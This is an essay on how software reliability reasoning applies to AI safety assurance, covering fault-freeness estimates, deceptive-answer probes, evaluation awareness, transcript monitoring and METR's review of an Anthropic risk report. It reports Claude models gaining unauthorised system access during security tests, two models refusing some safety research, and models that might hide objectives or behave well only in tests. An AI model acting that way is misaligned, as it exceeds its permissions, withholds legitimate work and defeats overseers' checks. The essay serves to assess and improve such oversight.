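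The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but could not tell whether the company had relied on it when deciding how to use the model. They judged the argument by the standard for decisions where failure could be disastrous, which is stricter than the usual standard for research.

### What the rules demand

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that some of these presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control, and that tests of behaviour cannot supply this evidence. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it.

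Their argument applies to claims that something is absent from a model, particularly something the model might hide. They accept that testing can be enough to show that a model has a capability, since one clear success proves it, or to put limits on its bias.

One objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without certainty, using tests and safety cases to show that failure is unlikely enough. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. The reply is fair, but a law can require evidence without requiring proof. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish what would satisfy a law from what an independent expert could verify, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts. Their argument is strongest against a company that presents clean test results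 as proof that its model has no hidden aims.

People who doubt that testing is enough would change their minds if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models. They concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to catch what testing misses.

### Getting back to the conditions of use

After the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators added emissions tests on public roads. Testers of language models can try something similar by building tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with some of the research. The researchers also found that none of the models could reliably distinguish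 the tests from records of real use.

This check addresses the source of the problem, because a model that can't recognise a test can't limit its good behaviour to tests. But a model may carry information that its answers don't reveal, as Manek's probes suggest, and a newer model may detect what these four missed. Realistic tests also cover rare situations poorly. Ordinary records contain few occasions when a model could do something disastrous, so testers have to invent them, and an invented opportunity may be so convenient that the model suspects a test.

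Monitoring a model after release avoids the sampling problem, since the demands are real, but real people suffer any failures, and someone has to notice them. A monitor can easily miss something. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 of its own transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August.

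Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is much better coverage, but when Claude checks Claude, the checker may share the blind spots of what it checks, a problem Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs. Monitoring also can't reveal what a model will do in a situation that has not yet come up.

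Signals from inside a model could help where its behaviour is uninformative. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, though, such a probe will raise about 100 false alarms for each deception it catches. Reviewers can manage that if they have time to examine every alarm and can recognise a deceptive answer when they see one.

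A probe for evaluation awareness also depends on the examples used to define it. Manek built his from 203 pairs of artificial prompts, with one prompt in each pair resembling a test and the other resembling real use. A model might respond to a difference that none of those pairs contains, as the Volkswagen software responded to a steering wheel that never moved. Nothing in the pairs would then lead the probe to detect that difference.

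## How should the two kinds of evidence be combined?

An engineer who has to approve the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor usually has records of test runs without a failure and reports that reviewers and proof tools found no faults. It isn't obvious how to combine the two. The test runs let the engineer estimate an upper limit on the program's failure rate, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong can't say whether the program will fail once in a million demands or once in a billion.

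Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful development and checking are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than that it fails at a particular rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) turned this idea into a theory of how regulators approve software. Inspection is used to estimate the probability that the program is fault-free, and testing limits how bad the program can be if it has a fault.

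"Fault" here means only a defect that could cause the kind of failure the engineer is worried about, in the conditions where the program will run. The date-counting program that gets 2100 wrong is therefore fault-free at the library but not at the property company.

### The formula

A program can get through n demands without failing in two ways. It may have no fault, in which case it is certain to succeed, or it may have a fault and be lucky. Let p_nf be the probability that the program is fault-free (the letters stand for "non-faulty"), and let q be the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have a fault. If the demands are independent, the two possibilities have these probabilities:

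- The program is fault-free and survives: p_nf × 1
- The program has a fault and survives: (1 − p_nf) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Adding them gives the probability of surviving n demands:

P = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. A program with a 90% chance of being fault-free therefore has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it.

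The more a program will be used, the lower its failure rate must be for an engineer to be confident that it won't fail during that use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, give the figures for an engineer who wants to be 99% sure of seeing no failures. If she expects 100 demands, the program must fail no more than about once in 10,000 demands. If she expects 10,000, the limit is about once in a million. But if she is 99% sure that the program is fault-free, she can be 99% sure of seeing no failures over any number of demands.

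Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine aircraft software with a 90% chance of being fault-free. Few people would board the plane on that assurance alone if faulty software could cause a catastrophic failure on one flight in a hundred. Test flights can show that such a high failure rate is very unlikely.

### A worked example

Suppose inspection justifies a 90% chance that a program is fault-free. The program has then passed 10,000 demands without a failure, and its owner wants to know the chance that it will handle the next 100,000. That is the chance of surviving all 110,000 demands, divided by the chance of surviving the first 10,000:

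[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹¹⁰⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰]

If a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 demands, the numerator is almost exactly 0.9 and the denominator is 0.937, so the probability is about 96%. Using only the test record and the t₀/(t + t₀) rule would give about 9%.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the 0.9. Before any testing, the owner could already claim a 90% chance of no failures, and 10,000 successful tests added six percentage points. If inspection had justified only 0.5, the answer would be 73%. If the program certainly had a fault, its chance of no failures would be about one in 22,000. The calculation therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 0.9.

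### Assuming the worst

The owner also doesn't know q. Strigini and Povyakalo's solution is to use whichever value gives the lowest answer, which is neither very high nor very low:

| Failure rate if there is a fault | Chance of no failure in the next 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.1% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 92.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

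After a program passes 10,000 tests, the most damaging fault it could still have is one rare enough to have escaped them but common enough to cause a failure soon afterwards. A fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 demands would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, so a program that passed them probably has no such fault. If a fault causes a failure only once in a million demands, it will probably stay hidden for the next 100,000 demands.

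Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the owner needn't consider more complicated beliefs about q, because spreading her belief over many possible failure rates can never give a lower answer than the single worst rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this result to people who can say a little more about q, such as how likely it is to fall within certain ranges. Its general solution also provides a check on the table. At the worst value of q, the answer must equal (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by 110,000/10,000. With q at about one in 40,400, that is 0.0843 × 11, or 92.7%.

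A prior that looks cautious can make a program's owner overconfident. An owner who knows nothing about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which means expecting a faulty program to fail on half of all demands. Nearly all such programs would fail within the first few tests, so after 10,000 successes she would conclude that hers was almost certainly fault-free. She would put its chance of surviving the next 100,000 demands at 99.999%, when the worst case is 92.7%.

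When the numbers of past and future demands are both large, the worst case depends only on p_nf and the ratio of future demands to those already passed. The table below shows the results of Strigini and Povyakalo's method for nine combinations.

| Probability of being fault-free | A tenth as many to come | As many to come | Ten times as many to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
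| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 0.99 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Even a modest belief that a program is fault-free is useful for predicting its performance over short periods. If a car manufacturer gives its braking software a 50% chance of being fault-free, and the fleet then drives for a year without a failure, the chance of a second year without a failure is at least 83%.

### How aviation extends its trust

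Developers follow the guidance in DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, to get software approved for civil aircraft. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Much of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code, and tracing each to the next.

This is puzzling, because the safety requirement is about failures. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure during the life of all aircraft of one type, and reading documents doesn't measure how often anything fails. Inspectors at this stage don't expect to find faults, and if they found some, they would start to doubt the whole development process. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra objectives for Level A increase confidence that the software is fault-free.

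Test flights then deal with the possibility that it isn't. There may be only about 1,000 of them before approval, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time Rushby and colleagues wrote. Success in 1,000 flights adds practically no confidence that a fleet will complete that many without a failure. But regulators at first need confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the flights become evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

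Suppose inspection justifies a 99% chance that the software is fault-free, and the fleet grows as follows:

| Period | Flights completed | Flights to come | Worst-case chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.3% |
| Second six months | 11,000 | 20,000 | 99.6% |
| Third six months | 31,000 | 40,000 | 99.7% |
| Whole lifetime, judged at the start | 1,000 | 100 million | 99.0% |

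The risks for the separate periods can't be added together, because each row assumes the fault that would be worst for that period. The chance that this software ever causes such a failure is at most 1%, but spreading the decision over several periods doesn't remove that risk. The passengers in the first six months provide the evidence that protects those in the next six, much as Waymo's passengers did.

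The method also requires regulators to react strongly when a program fails. The probability that the program is fault-free drops to zero, and a cautious observer has to assume that its failure rate may be high. Strigini and Povyakalo think this reaction is appropriate. When a product with a reputation for being nearly immune to design faults shows signs of one, people normally withdraw it until someone has fixed the fault or shown that the risk is acceptable.

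Regulators don't always ground an aircraft when they know its software has a dangerous fault. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software called MCAS, acting on false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. That December, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

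### Where could the 0.9 come from?

Testing alone can't establish the probability that a program is fault-free. Zhao and colleagues tried to calculate how much a long run without failures should raise that probability, again assuming the worst about anything the assessor had not specified. The result was too pessimistic to be useful. A program may have a fault so rare that no practical test could distinguish the program from a fault-free one, so passing the tests does almost nothing to rule out such a fault. Zhao and colleagues then asked assessors to rule out beliefs they found unreasonable before seeing the test results.

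Strigini and Povyakalo describe two other sources of evidence. One is similar products that the company made in the same way and that turned out to be fault-free. Nobody can be certain that they were, but years of use without a failure can show that any remaining faults cause failures extremely rarely, and the method still works if "fault-free" is replaced with "almost never fails".

The other source is an estimate of how many faults the inspectors missed. Suppose a company estimates from its records that a small program like this one contains two faults on average before checking, and that its checks catch 95% of them. That leaves 0.1 faults on average. If faults occur and escape independently, the chance that none remains is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the checks caught only 54%, as Basili and Selby's code readers did, the chance would be about 40%.

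Hardly anyone has the records needed for this. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged that evidence about how well development methods work was not widely available, and thought their approach would suit organisations that collect such data themselves. Two years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Knight and Leveson's experiment provides some rare data. Of their 27 programs, 6 never failed in a million runs, which suggests at most a 22% chance that a program is fault-free. But students wrote those programs, and nobody inspected them to aviation standards.

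Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to get better numbers. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had all met a given group of DO-178C objectives, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of the kind of mistake those objectives are meant to catch. They could also count how many such systems have been in service without ever failing that way. But certifiers' guesses may be poor. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people who estimate probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. An expert on critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

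Program size is a more basic problem. Suppose a program is a thousand times as large as the one above and starts with 2,000 faults. Checks that catch 95% of them leave about 100, and the chance that none remains is e^(−100), effectively zero. Even if checks caught 99.9%, two faults would remain on average, and the chance of none would be 14%. Counting only dangerous faults improves the odds, but Zhao and colleagues restrict their claims to systems simple enough that the designers had a realistic chance of getting everything right.

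### When both kinds of evidence share a mistake

The formula assumes that the inspection and the tests can each catch what the other missed. But if the specification contains the wrong leap-year rule, the faulty date program will pass both a proof and any test whose expected answers come from the specification. The proof raises p_nf and the tests appear to confirm the higher value, although neither could have exposed the mistake.

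The oracle that marks the tests may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the program has a fault and, independently, a 1% chance that the oracle marks every output as correct. However many tests the program passes, there is still about a one in 900 chance that it has a fault the oracle has missed. That risk may be acceptable in a payroll program, but not in one that controls a reactor.

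Engineers can sometimes avoid the problems of program size and shared mistakes by pairing a large program with a small one. Zhao and colleagues describe a protection system design, analysed earlier by Littlewood and Rushby, in which either program can shut the plant down. The large program probably has faults, so engineers test it to estimate its failure rate. The small one is simple enough to inspect thoroughly, so they estimate the probability that it has no faults.

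If the large program fails once in 10,000 demands, and the small one has a 1% chance of having a fault, then the pair fails at most once in a million demands. This figure is cautious because it assumes a faulty small program would fail whenever the large one did. Engineers can multiply these two numbers because whether the small program has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand can't make a fault more likely. They couldn't simply multiply the failure rates of two faulty programs, because, as Knight and Leveson found, such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The result can still be misleading if both estimates are wrong for the same reason, for instance because both teams trusted the same specification.

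The same arrangement could limit some of the harm a trained program might do. A hospital could let a neural network recommend drugs, and have a short program that has been proved correct block any dose above a safe maximum. That would protect patients from overdoses, though not from getting the wrong drug.

### Applying the method to trained programs

The mathematics is the same whether people wrote a program or trained it. In 2019 Xingyu Zhao and colleagues adapted this kind of reasoning to driverless cars, so that assessors could count what they knew about a car before its road tests as well as the miles it had driven. Salako and Muhammad's results also apply to any program whose failures are independent and equally likely on every demand; their example is protection functions in autonomous vehicles. But they warn that even small departures from independence can change the answer significantly,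 and the failures of a language model that works on one task for hours and remembers what it did earlier are far from independent.

Estimating p_nf is harder. A language model that makes mistakes every day obviously has faults, so an assessor could restrict the question to faults that might lead to a catastrophe, such as a hidden aim that the developers did not intend. But she would still need a reason to put the chance that the model has none at 0.9 rather than 0.5, and current tools for inspecting models can't provide a trustworthy figure.

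Testing should limit q, but it is less reliable if a model recognises tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a direct check that compared models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what many people would expect. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that the tests can at least help rank models, though it doesn't show how often the best of them will do something disastrous.

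Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could verify. She adds that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught it to do well on those tests.

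### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of an assessment made without a formula. In one part, it argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, was low. Several of its claims resemble terms in Rushby and colleagues' theory. The claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed corresponds to p_nf. Other claims give reasons to expect limited damage if that one is wrong, namely that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm.

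Anthropic supports the first of these claims in four ways: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the new models, and its tests of them. It judges that some of these alone make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and others only "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining evidence this way is reasonable to the extent that the four arguments could fail independently. If models can recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which the report lists as a limitation, both the tests for misalignment and the tests for covert abilities would be weaker evidence.

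METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

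So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. They didn't think anyone had established a high p_nf. They relied instead on how much harm a failure could do, which the formula leaves out. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without being noticed is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever hidden aims it has. But this reassurance may not apply to the next, more capable model, even if the company trains and monitors it in the same way.

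Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A Bayesian calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor initially thinks low risk is four times as likely as high risk, and the company's methods indicate low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also indicate low risk 5% of the time when the risk is high, a favourable report raises her odds of low risk from 4 to 1 to 76 to 1. If they would do so 80% of the time, a report that is just as long and careful could raise her odds only to 4.75 to 1.

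The reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

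Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR had extensive private data for its next review, which concerned the separate risk that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
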